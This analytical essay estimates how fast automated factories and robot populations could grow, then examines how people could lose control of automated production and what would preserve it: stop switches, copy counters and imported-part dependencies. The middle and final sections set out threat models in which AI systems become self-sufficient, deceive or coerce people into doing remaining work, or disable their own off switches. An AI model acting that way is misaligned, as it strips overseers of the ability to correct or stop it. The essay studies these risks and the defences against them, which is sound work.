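If r is 0.7, the robots take one year to match human production. That time doesn't depend on q, the rate of human production, because a higher q raises both the number of robots and the number needed to match it. A higher q makes the population larger at any given date, but r determines how fast it eventually grows.

### Two estimates of the doubling time

In a Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar made two rough calculations of how fast the number of robots could double, assuming today's machinery and enough AI labour to run all of it.

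**From the value of factories.** In 2022 American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value. (The note prints billions, but must mean trillions.) If all that output consisted of new buildings and equipment, manufacturers could duplicate what they had in

5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years

If each machine starts work as soon as it is finished, as in the lunar factory's cooperative growth, the doubling time falls to

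ln 2 × 2.1 = 1.4 years

If 8% of the equipment wears out each year, the growth rate falls from 48% to 40% a year and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

Davidson and Hadshar start from the two-year figure and adjust it. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and roughly half of production costs go on human labour, both of which suggest slower growth. But automated factories could run day and night, and they think better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4. They end up with a doubling time of about a year or less. Most of the speedup comes from the management correction, which rests on the same productivity gaps between firms as their estimate of a tenfold gain from AI direction.

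**From a robot's earnings.** An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock does three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that good AI control makes it twice as productive per hour:

$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

At a cost of $100,000, the robot pays for itself in 100,000 ÷ 240,000 of a year, or 5 months.

The $100,000 covers only a small part of the cost of the factory, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. A population that doubles every year has to build a second set of factories within the year, so this part of the cost rises tenfold. Suppose factories account for $20,000 of the robot's price. If the population doubles every T years, each robot has to earn enough in that time to cover

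$80,000 + $20,000 × 10/T

At $240,000 a year, it does so when T is 1.1 years. If factories account for half of the price, T is about 1.5 years. Davidson and Hadshar get 1 to 2 years after making this correction and allowing for the cost of building quickly. They then halve this estimate, assuming that AI replaces expensive human office work, and again get about a year or less.

They put less weight on this second method, with good reason. A robot can earn $240,000 a year only while robots are scarce, because the price of manual work would fall as robots became more common. Outside investment could also make the population grow faster than its earnings allow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a robot with a 200% annual return would attract so much investment that only the speed of construction would at first limit growth.

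Davidson and Hadshar's note gives two estimates of the initial doubling time, "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The arguments just before the second estimate mostly favour the shorter time, since people would help and existing factories could switch to robots. The past cases the note lists, such as solar panels and electric cars, doubled about every two years. Over ten years, a population that doubles every year grows about 1,000-fold, while one that doubles every three years grows only tenfold.

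### An input-output model of a robot economy

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) follows the supply chain back to mines and power stations, which neither of the previous calculations does. It uses American government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder is a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving.

To illustrate the method with a single industry, suppose $1 of machinery produces $1 of goods a year. The industry uses 30 cents of those goods as materials and 10 cents to replace worn-out machines. The remaining 60 cents can become new machinery, so the industry grows by 60% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.6 = 1.2 years. With 400 industries, the calculation finds the mix that lets them all grow together at the highest possible rate. Von Neumann worked out how to compute this maximum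 in the 1930s, before he turned to self-copying machines.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer series behind Binder's article, adds one restriction at a time. Its growth rates assume 2017 production methods, with robots and computers doing all the work. The table converts these rates into doubling times.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Plants staffed around the clock, with normal downtime | Plants running every hour of the week |
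|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Industry must build the robots and computers | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Buildings take 6 months to enter use, equipment 1 month | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The cost of a robot has little effect on how fast the economy grows. Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, much faster than Davidson and Hadshar's, but the economy still takes about a year to double because it also has to build steelworks, power stations and roads. Making robots takes up only 1.4% of output. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and their AI needed ten times the computing, the doubling time in the first column would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

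The energy source matters more. With solar power and four hours of battery storage, the doubling time, excluding construction delays and consumption, is about 1.5 years instead of 0.9. Readers objected that four hours of storage is not enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

Today's economy could not grow this fast immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to 20%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this shift and finds that energy output would probably take four to five years to double for the first time, allowing for construction delays and ordinary consumption. Investing more at the start shortens the doubling time, but less than proportionally. In a simplified version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if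 13% of national income goes into the automated sector, and in about twelve years if only 0.1% does.

The model could also underestimate growth, because it is based on 2017 factories, which suit human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes offices and other facilities that only people need, uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and brings back older methods that use more labour and less equipment. A 1947 steel mill, for example, employed many more people per ton but used less machinery, which makes sense if labour is almost free. These changes reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months. Removing the offices is the safest assumption. The others depend on estimates from small changes in wages or equipment, which may not hold for such large ones.

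### How one slow input sets the pace

Suppose factories make 100,000 robots a year and the supply of everything needed to make them, except chips, doubles annually. Chip plants already make enough for 800,000 robots a year, but their output doubles only every three years.

| Year | Robots the other inputs would allow | Robots the chips would allow | Robots made that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 800,000 | 100,000 |
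| 3 | 800,000 | 1.6 million | 800,000 |
| 4.5 | 2.3 million | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |
| 6 | 6.4 million | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |
| 9 | 51 million | 6.4 million | 6.4 million |
| 12 | 410 million | 12.8 million | 12.8 million |

Robot output doubles every year for the first four and a half years, with no sign that chips will later limit it. After that it doubles every three years, and by year 12 the other industries could support 32 times as many robots as the chip supply allows. Redesigning the robot to use half as many chips would postpone the slowdown until year 6. Output from then on would be twice what it would otherwise have been, but it would still take three years to double.

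Growth can speed up again only if spare machines are used to expand the slow input. In Binder's model, that input is electricity. Machinery and metals double within months, but electricity needs a lot of equipment and takes 2.4 years to double, even with plants running around the clock and no construction delays. Construction then shifts towards power stations, and the next two doublings take 1.4 and 1.1 years.

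People disagree about whether the same thing would work for chips. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year could be hard with current technology, since chipmaking is very complex and its equipment takes a long time to deliver. Binder replied that chip plants make up only a small share of all the equipment needed, so the economy could spare the resources to build extra ones, but accepted that the model might miss a bottleneck within a larger industry. The reader's doubt seems reasonable, because the tables record how many dollars of equipment a chip plant needs but not that a single company makes its most advanced printing machines.

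### How experience could shorten the doubling time

Costs usually fall as an industry makes more of something. An experience curve measures the fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production. Todd assumes 20%, the rate for solar power, so after ten doublings a robot that costs $100,000 today would cost

$100,000 × 0.8^10 = about $10,700

If robots and factories take half as much work to build, a machine population can build them twice as fast, so its doubling time halves. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double for costs to halve.

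| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

They found no trustworthy data for robots and assumed a range of 1 to 5. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve every three doublings, which is close to Todd's 20%. Each doubling then takes 79% as long as the last: 1 year, 0.79, 0.63, 0.5 and so on. Ten doublings take 4.4 years instead of 10. But the infinite series adds up to only 4.8 years, so the population would become infinite within five years. The curve must therefore stop applying at some point.

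### Could the doubling time fall to days?

Davidson and Hadshar extended the curve until robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. At 100 watts each, about the power of a human body, that would support 100 trillion robots, a billion times the number of humanoids that companies had ever made. If the doubling time starts at a year, it falls to

- about 6 days if costs halve every five doublings
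- about 9 hours if they halve every three
- less than a second if they halve with each one.

The last figure is absurd, which is a reason to distrust the method. Davidson and Hadshar warn that it leaves out factories, infrastructure and other equipment, and that whatever improves most slowly could hold back the rest.

Energy supply has less room to grow than the number of robots does. World power use is about 18 terawatts, according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and 5% of sunlight is 10,000 terawatts. Humanoids could double about 30 times before reaching that limit, but total power could double only about nine times. At the table's rates for energy, nine doublings would cut costs by a factor of between 2 and 23, compared with a thousandfold fall for robots in the middle case. Solar costs might fall further, because solar supplies only part of today's energy and so has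 more doublings left.

A population that runs on solar power also can't grow faster than its panels replace the energy used to make them. If making a panel takes 100 megajoules and the panel produces 10 a day, it replaces that energy in 10 days. Even if nothing else slowed growth, the population would take 0.693 × 10, or about 7 days, to double. Binder estimates that today's solar power, including its equipment and supply chain, takes 1.6 years to produce the energy used to build it, which gives a doubling time of at least 1.1 years.

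This rules out doubling in days with current panels but doesn't set a permanent limit. Most of a panel's material protects it for 25 years outdoors, and a population that doubles every few months doesn't need panels to last that long. Binder's redesigned system, with panels that last one year, storage, and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, would take about 10 days to generate the energy used to make it. After adding the energy needed to build the factories, and delays in transport, Binder puts the shortest doubling time between about ten days and a month. The design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and it excludes molecular-scale manufacturing. Its doubling time would be much longer than Davidson and Hadshar's nine hours.

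Construction time is another obstacle, because experience curves measure cost rather than time. If machinery produces a times its own value each year and new machinery takes L years to enter service, the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

If machinery produces 0.8 times its own value each year (a = 0.8) and new factories take six months to finish, the population doubles in 14 months. Making the machinery ten times as productive shortens the doubling time only to 3.5 months. To double every week when factories take three months to finish, machinery would have to produce its own value about 300,000 times a year. The only realistic way to double in a week is to finish new factories within days.

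Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar first called days or weeks an upper bound on the speed of growth, but one of them accepted in the comments on Forethought's post that this was wrong. Machine populations might double faster than animal populations, or more slowly because they would have to build things animals cannot, such as power stations. Binder's energy estimate is better evidence that doubling within weeks is possible, but it covers only energy. Binder expects the production of chips, robots and vehicles to be harder to speed up because they have longer supply chains.

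### Why the estimates differ

The estimates for human-run and automated production are close. Denain and Rivière think people could double the output of established robot types every 10 to 16 months after a surge in demand, and Binder's automated economy doubles in about 14 months before accounting for consumption. The main difference is how long the growth could last. Robot makers run by people would draw workers, materials and parts from a much larger economy, and would slow once they had used up what it could spare. In an automated economy, the suppliers and the workforce double as well.

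Most of the disagreement therefore comes from whether machines can do every necessary job. Binder thinks a few exceptions would matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This works for tasks that most people can learn quickly. If the remaining task were repairing chipmaking equipment, retrained warehouse workers would not help for years.

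Faster technical progress accounts for most of the gap between a doubling time of a year and one of days. Binder's other assumptions have smaller effects. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive, switching to solar power, or waiting two years for each building would each lengthen the doubling time by less than a factor of two.

The share of output that people consume matters about as much. In Binder's article, an economy that reinvests only half its output doubles every 20 months. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would want so many goods if people stayed in control, since nobody buys a car every other day. Another reader replied that an arms race has no natural limit. Competition between countries could keep reinvestment high even if consumers had all they wanted.

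In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* found no decisive evidence of this kind of growth in any of 12 economic indicators. This is only weak evidence against the models, because they describe what would happen after full automation. Early growth in robot production will also be a poor guide to how long that growth can last. In the chip example, the first four years showed no sign of the slowdown that followed.

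## How could people lose control of automated production?

The owner of a thousand automated factories can control them as firmly as one, provided that someone can still set what they make and shut them down. Fast growth does not by itself take that control away. People could lose it in at least four ways, which need very different amounts of automation.

| How people lose control | What the machines must be able to do |
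|---|---|
| AI systems stop needing people | Everything, if they are to survive with nobody left (full closure); much less, if some people still work for them |
| A small group stops needing workers | The manual work and repairs in the plants the group relies on |
| Control fades as rivals automate | Management only |
| The machines evolve | Copy their own designs and build from the copies unchecked, with close to full closure |

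### AI systems that no longer need people

AI runs on chips, which need electricity, cooling, repairs and eventually replacement. People still do or direct nearly all of this work, so an AI system that got rid of them would soon stop running. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed watching for the point at which AI could keep running without people. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died.

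This amounts to full closure of matter, energy and information, including the chip plants that Ellery left out and Metzger and colleagues postponed. The robots would first have to maintain the power supply, the buildings and one another. The AI systems could add some copies of themselves by making their software more efficient, but after that they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips on them, and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for materials that ran short and protection against rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

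Control could slip away as follows:

1. Companies automate chipmaking, mining and power generation because it is profitable.
2. The AI systems depend on fewer and fewer people. In the interview in Asterisk, Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions.
3. An AI system whose aims conflict with people's loses a reason to keep them alive or in charge, because its hardware no longer depends on them.
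4. If people cannot switch the system off either, it can use the factories for its own aims.

Self-sufficiency would remove one restraint on an AI system, its dependence on people, but would not make the system hostile. That dependence only restrains a system that plans ahead and aims to keep running. A reckless system could do enormous damage while it still depended on people for everything.

Cotra argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient to survive killing everyone. They could take over much earlier, though, because they might deceive or coerce people into doing the remaining physical work. She thinks this becomes a serious concern once they need only thousands or hundreds of people, since a small number of defectors or captives would then be enough.

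In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests judging how close this is by asking how much output an industry would lose if all the people in it stopped work. Today, every major industry would lose 100%. She calls the point where machines alone can produce anything at all "adequacy". At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the industry more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise output, because they would only be slowing production down.

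Machines can reach adequacy without being self-sufficient. Suppose 1,000 machines, with human help, build 400 more each year while 100 wear out. If the people leave and output drops by 90%, the machines build only 40 a year and their number shrinks. They would need to keep at least a quarter of their former output to replace the machines that wear out. A company is unlikely to test for adequacy, because it would have to send its staff home and accept the collapse in production, so machines could reach it without anyone noticing.

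Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who debated her in Asterisk, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's doubts are mostly practical. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week is of little use, and robots cannot yet match the human hand. Much chipmaking knowledge is unwritten. He thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Even if robots did 99% of every job, a person would still have to be on site for the last 1%, whether at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole.

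Cotra replies that chips are valuable enough for companies to train AI on what experienced workers know, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. This is a fair answer about knowledge, but it is less convincing about the scattered physical jobs, which would need reliable general-purpose robots in many places. The shortages of reducers and the record on repairs both support Lee on the physical jobs.

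But Lee's objection is much more reassuring about extinction than about takeover. He accepts that an AI system could in theory run a whole society of people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would not tolerate it.

### Owners who no longer need workers

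People's power to refuse work limits what human owners and rulers can do. A factory owner who wants to make something the workforce finds abhorrent, or to keep all the proceeds, risks a strike. If machines take over the manual work and then the repairs, a strike no longer stops production. If software takes over management as well, there are no managers left to object or to warn anyone outside. Whoever controls the plant can then run it against the wishes of nearly everyone else.

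Two disputes in South Korea in 2026 give some idea of how much of this power remains. On 23 April about 40,000 members of Samsung's unions attended a rally. According to union figures reported in *Samsung strike could shake trust in chip supply chain, economist warns*, output on that night's shift fell by 18.4% at the memory-chip plants and by 58.1% at the foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Wccftech's *Samsung Braces For Unprecedented Chaos After Union Rally* describes the memory plants as highly mechanised and the foundry lines as more labour-intensive. In percentage terms, output therefore fell less than a third as much at the more automated plants, although this was a single shift and the share of workers who stayed away may have differed between the two kinds of plant.

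TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, reported in May that analysts expected even a long strike to have little effect on Samsung's quarterly revenue, partly because of automation. Automation had weakened the workers' bargaining position, but they still had some leverage. JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) reports that Samsung and the union reached a tentative agreement on a profit-linked bonus pool eight hours before a planned general strike, after the labour minister joined the talks himself. One likely reason Samsung settled is that large customers such as Nvidia care about steady supply, so the trust lost in a short stoppage could hurt the company more than the lost chips.

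The dispute at Hyundai Motor was partly about robots. In January the union warned that "not a single robot" could enter its workplaces without its agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). The union later went on strike for 60 hours, which stopped the lines for 120 hours because Hyundai runs two shifts. The industry estimated the loss at 55,200 vehicles.

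The tentative deal in August brought higher pay, large bonuses and 500 new production jobs. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal* reports a promise to share information about robots and respond jointly to changes. The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s union reaches tentative wage deal, averting more strikes* describes an agreement to discuss employment when the company rolls out new businesses. Neither comes close to a veto. Hyundai still plans to start using humanoids at its plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028. The union could stop the lines because people still ran them, and it used most of that power to bargain over pay.

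Refusal matters even more in government. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that officials and soldiers sometimes refuse or delay clearly unlawful orders. Several South Korean commanders did so during a constitutional crisis in 2024, which probably prevented something worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police and army, and cannot do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. A ruler with autonomous weapons would depend less on soldiers, and automating the weapons factories would also reduce the need for workers to replace weapons lost in combat. In Ukraine, people still assemble, arm and fly the drones.

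A group that ran its factories without workers would still have to buy chips, magnets and electricity. Its suppliers could stop production by refusing to sell, as happened to some carmakers when China restricted magnet exports in 2025. But a supplier on another continent may not know or care what the buyer is making, and a government can stockpile chips or take over the power stations. The power to refuse would therefore pass from many workers to a few companies and states. The group would need full closure, the ability to make everything its factories use, only if those companies and states also refused.

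Owners also have to obey the law. This restrains companies, but it gives little protection when the small group is the government or has the support of its security forces.

### Control that fades without a decision

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a slower process, in which nobody seizes anything. Applied to manufacturing, it might run like this:

1. One company lets software choose its suppliers and plan its production, and becomes faster and cheaper.
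2. Its rivals do the same to keep up. Those that insist on human review lose business.
3. The decisions become too fast, numerous and complex to check, so people approve what they cannot judge.
4. Companies and workers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, so fewer people could take the decisions back.

All of this could happen while people still did every manual job in the factory. It requires automated management but no progress towards closure.

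The third step could happen partly because the number of decisions outgrows the time people have to check them. At Midea's plant in Guangzhou, an employee takes five minutes to approve each change of product that the agents arrange, so one person could check 96 decisions in an eight-hour day. If the number of decisions doubled every year and the staff stayed the same, after three years that person would have 37.5 seconds for each. The plant could hire seven more people, but a rival that did not would have lower costs. It could also have another AI system check the decisions, but people would then have to trust that system.

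Human review also slows progress more as the rest of the work gets faster. Suppose a human check adds two days to each change in a drone's design. If a change otherwise takes 14 days, the check reduces the number of changes from 26 a year to 23, which most armies would accept. If software cuts the rest of the work to one day, the same check reduces the number from 365 a year to about 122. The pressure to drop the check is then far greater, even though nobody has become more reckless.

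People might not experience this as a loss. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" form of disempowerment, in which people grow richer while machines make more and more of the economic decisions. In the "absolute" form, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until even basic goods become hard to afford. Governments might not prevent the first form from leading to the second. States funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them, and a state funded by taxes on automated industry could behave the same way.

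Military rivalry adds to the pressure. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google and Airbus, argues in *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* that if machines do most of the fighting, victory will go to the power that can combine AI with robotics and build the resulting machines by the million. He thinks China is that power today. His article is a 2026 guest commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank that does not necessarily share his view.

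In 2024, Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots, compared with 32,200 in the United States and about 27,000 in Germany. By mid-2026, the Pentagon had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems ordered under its drone initiative. Urbanski also sees a demographic motive, since China's workforce will shrink by at least a quarter by 2050 and Germany struggles to find enough volunteers for its army.

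Urbanski also quotes a much harder-to-believe estimate that China's civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year. That is about 60 times as many drones as the whole world made in 2025, and Denain and Rivière consider a billion a very ambitious figure for world output in 2030. Urbanski himself notes that AI robots still fail nine out of ten everyday tasks and that China has not fought a war since 1979.

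His argument is about quantity, and China built its lead in factories that people manage. A race to build more robots would push people out of management only where they slowed production. This seems most likely in wartime, when designs change within weeks and each side fears that the other has already dropped its checks. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence and economic planning to fall behind those that hand more power to AI. If governments believe this, they may automate further even if all of them would prefer to keep people in charge.

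In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, says he thinks people would resist a gradual loss of control. He objects that gradual scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that restrains it. The societies in them slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and sometimes reverse a trend. He borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He also expects the conflict to start early, because people respond to what they think is coming. This fits the case of Hyundai's union, which began its campaign two years before the first planned deployment.

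Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that companies will use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which will make them richer still, while unions lose leverage because employers have an alternative. Jedlička is probably right that a smooth, unopposed decline is the least likely outcome. But opposition works best while people still have something to withhold, and in an arms race it would have to succeed in rival countries at about the same time. The Hyundai strikes show that workers will resist but may settle for money.

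### Machines that evolve

In all the cases so far, the machines do what their designers intended or what their software instructs them to do. Machines that copy themselves could also drift from their design. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, their offspring inherit those differences, and the differences affect how many offspring each individual leaves.

Von Neumann's scheme allows variation, inheritance and selection. An error in copying a machine's instruction tape passes to its offspring, while a dent in its arm disappears with that machine because the dent is not on the tape. Even if most copying errors leave the offspring unable to reproduce, the occasional harmless or useful one would survive.

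Suppose that in a population of 1,000 machines, each of which makes goods as well as copies of itself, things go wrong in this way:

1. A copying error causes one machine to skip the goods and spend all its time on copies.
2. Its descendants inherit the error and double every six months, while the normal machines double every year.
3. After ten years there are about a million machines of each kind.
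4. From then on the changed machines are in the majority, and a growing share of the population makes nothing that people want.

Taylor and Dorin explain in *Self-Reproducing Machines* that some researchers want machines to evolve, in the hope of producing AI more capable than anything people could design. Those who want self-copying machines for manufacturing usually prefer exact copies, as Moore did, and try to design the machines so that they can't evolve.

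A factory should be able to catch copying errors in its instructions fairly easily, at least accidental ones. Computers can detect them with a checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents. If the copy's checksum differs from the original's, the computer discards the copy and tries again. The 1980 lunar factory needed 272 billion bits for its own description. If a copier made one random error per trillion bits, about one copy in four would contain a mistake. A simple 32-bit checksum would miss only about one faulty copy in 4 billion, and longer ones make a miss practically impossible.

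Central design also removes inheritance. If every plant downloads its plans from one master file, a machine with a corrupted copy builds faulty products until someone replaces the copy, but it does not pass the fault on to descendants. Even without central design, the individual machines in a factory don't reproduce, so a defective grinding machine makes bad gears but does not pass its defect on to other grinding machines.

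Errors could still accumulate outside the files. A machine tool with a worn screw cuts slightly inaccurate screws, and if those go into the next machine tool, it will be inaccurate too. A checksum cannot detect this. Factories deal with it by measuring parts against an independent standard, so a population with full closure would have to maintain its own standards. This drift would more likely make the machines worse at their work than give them new abilities.

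These protections are much weaker against deliberate changes by people or AI systems. A checksum can confirm that a plant received the approved design, but not that the design is good. Selection could also return if many sites controlled their own designs and competed for materials. The sites that put the most into expansion would grow fastest, spreading their designs and management software even without copying errors. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar competitive pressure among companies. Cheating that spreads from one AI agent to another could also cause changes that no check on the design files would catch.

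Grey goo, the best-known fear about self-copying machines, involves machines much smaller than factories. Drexler introduced the term in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* for microscopic replicators that escape and turn living matter into copies of themselves. He calculated that a replicator that copied itself every 1,000 seconds would have more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours, if its supply of chemicals lasted. Someone could design such a machine deliberately, so the scenario doesn't depend on evolution. However, the replicator would need complete closure in the open environment, getting all its materials and energy from whatever it lands on. Factories that need hardened steel, magnets and pure silicon cannot spread through a forest this way.

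In 2004 Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo", because it had raised fears that hindered research on nanotechnology that does not copy itself. That year he and Chris Phoenix also argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-roaming replicators, since small factories with machines fixed in place would be simpler and more efficient. That removes the commercial reason to build grey goo, but it would not stop someone who wanted it as a weapon.

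## What would keep people in control of automated production?

An emergency stop button, a shortage of chips and a safety law can all restrain an automated factory, but each gives people a different kind of control. The table distinguishes four kinds, using an imaginary water pump factory as an example.

| Power | How people might lose it |
|---|---|
| To stop the plant | The machines ignore the command, or the city needs pumps too badly for anyone to give it |
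| To decide what the plant makes | Software accepts an order for drone motors, and nobody reviews it |
| To decide whether it expands | The plant uses some of its steel to build a second line that no person approved |
| To know what it is doing | The monthly report lists 1,000 pumps, but the plant made 1,500 |

A regulator who can cut off a plant's electricity but can't find out what the plant makes won't know when to act. The owner's switch may be enough when a machine malfunctions, but if the owner is the danger, someone else has to be able to act, such as a supplier, the electricity company or a government.

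### Emergency stops and remote switches

An emergency stop halts a machine or a production line when somebody presses a button. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, also covers protective stops, which halt a robot automatically when, for example, a person walks into its working area. Both protect well against a faulty robot, but they do nothing about a factory that runs smoothly while making the wrong product. Nobody is there to press the emergency stop on a lights-out shift, and a hostile owner would choose not to press it.

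Cutting the power is more thorough than sending a stop command. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, requires machines to have isolators that disconnect them from every energy source. People must be able to lock an isolator if reconnecting the machine could endanger someone. A padlock has the advantage that software can't remove it, although a repair robot might be able to. The regulation lets some circuits stay live, for instance to hold parts in place, because a sudden loss of power can also be dangerous.

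Freitas and Gilbreath proposed a remote signal that would cut the main power supply of one, several or all of their lunar factories. They expected this to be fairly easy because a factory generates its power in one place and distributes it, whereas every cell in a living thing produces its own energy. They were less confident about machines of 100 kilograms to 10 tons, which might be very hard to stop once there were many of them. A humanoid robot weighs slightly less than 100 kilograms and carries its own battery. Cutting the power to its charger would still stop it within hours, unless it found another charger.

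A remote switch also creates a danger, because an enemy who learned the signal could shut down every factory at once. Freitas and Gilbreath wanted their factories to resist "corrupting signals" from outside, so a factory would have to distinguish a genuine stop order from a false one. It could do this with digital signatures, where the sender signs the order with a secret key and the factory obeys only orders with a valid signature. But an army would probably not want anyone else to hold the key to its weapons plants.

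People can also lose the power to stop a factory because they depend on its output, even if nothing technical fails. Freitas and Gilbreath asked whether Americans could "unplug" all their computers, or the government agency that pays their pensions, and thought it would be difficult or impossible. The best remedy is probably to keep stocks and alternative suppliers. A city with three months' supply of spare pumps could shut the pump plant for that long without running short.

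### Could a factory prevent its own shutdown?

Freitas and Gilbreath's team also asked whether engineers could build in an off switch that an outsider could always use and the system could never defeat. The team then turned the question round and asked what the simplest machine would be that could find such a switch and disable it. It concluded that the machine would need at least four abilities:

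- forming new concepts
- inspecting itself
- writing its own programs
- changing its own hardware.

A machine that lacked even one of these probably could not work out how to prevent its own shutdown. The team did not know whether having all four would be enough.

FANUC's machining cells are well below this threshold because they retry after small faults but don't redesign themselves. A machine population with full closure would be much closer. It would have to inspect and alter its own hardware to make repairs, and form concepts and write programs to design and plan the next factory. The abilities that would make the population self-sufficient are therefore nearly the same as those that would let it disable its off switch.

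One precaution is to keep the four abilities apart. For example, people could do all the repairs on the power supply, and the software that writes programs could have no access to the repair robots. This would help against a faulty system, but an owner could choose to reconnect the abilities. It would also make production somewhat less efficient, so competing companies might be tempted to drop the precaution.

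The team had little confidence in permanent rules built into the hardware, such as an instruction never to harm people. It thought clever software could get around them, and a machine skilled enough to repair itself could rewire them.

### Limiting the number of copies

A machine's instructions could include a counter that limits the number of generations. Suppose the first factory starts with a count of 10. Each time a factory makes a copy, both the factory and the copy continue with a count one lower. When every count reaches zero, there are 2^10, or 1,024, factories and none of them can make another.

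The counter that limits copying has to pass from parent to copy. If every new factory started with a fresh allowance of two copies, the population would grow without limit.

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) compares such counters to telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Telomeres shorten each time a human cell divides, which limits most cells to around 50 divisions. Cancer cells can escape this limit by producing an enzyme that rebuilds the caps. Ellery found that counters in machines are vulnerable to a similar failure. If one of the 1,024 factories had a broken counter and its descendants doubled every year, they would outnumber all the others after a little more than ten years.

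Checksums would catch most accidental errors in a counter, but they would not stop an owner from resetting it. Freitas and Gilbreath foresaw this problem with the "mule", a factory that a company sells without the software or process it needs to copy itself. They expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would restore the missing ability, and doubted that any government or company could contain the technology for long.

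As a last resort, they suggested machines that find and dismantle other machines. They argued that people could control an exponentially growing population by adding these destroyers at a constant rate, provided that destroying a machine was much faster than building one. This works only if people start early enough. For example, if a population of 1,000 machines doubles every year and people add 10 destroyers a year, each able to dismantle 60 machines a year, the population peaks at 1,600 and is gone by the fifth year. If each destroyer can dismantle only 40, the population reaches 5,600 after four years and keeps growing.

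### Depending on an imported part

A vitamin part, which the system cannot make for itself, limits expansion without relying on the machines to obey commands. In the earlier example, a 100-ton factory needed 4 tons of imported parts for each copy. If the owner has 40 tons in stock and cannot buy more, the factory and its descendants can build ten copies, and growth stops at 11 factories.

Stockpiling imports delays a shortage only briefly, because demand for them doubles along with the population. If both double every year, a 40-ton stockpile runs out in the fourth year and an 80-ton stockpile in the fifth.

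But the 11 factories would keep working. If a tenth of their imported parts wore out each year, they would need 4.4 tons of replacements annually. Without these, they would gradually fail or take parts from one another. Until then, their owner could still decide what they made, so the measure protects people's control over expansion much better than their control over products.

Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, propose two such dependencies for factories on the Moon. People on Earth would control the supply of salt, and a single hub at the lunar south pole would control nickel, cobalt, tungsten and selenium. Without either supply, the factories could not make certain magnets and sensors, among other things. They call these supplies kill switches, but withholding salt would not stop a factory immediately, because the proposed chemical processes recycle salt and the factory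 could keep running until it had lost too much. They also note that the salt restriction would not work on Mars, and that a central hub would become a bottleneck as the population grew.

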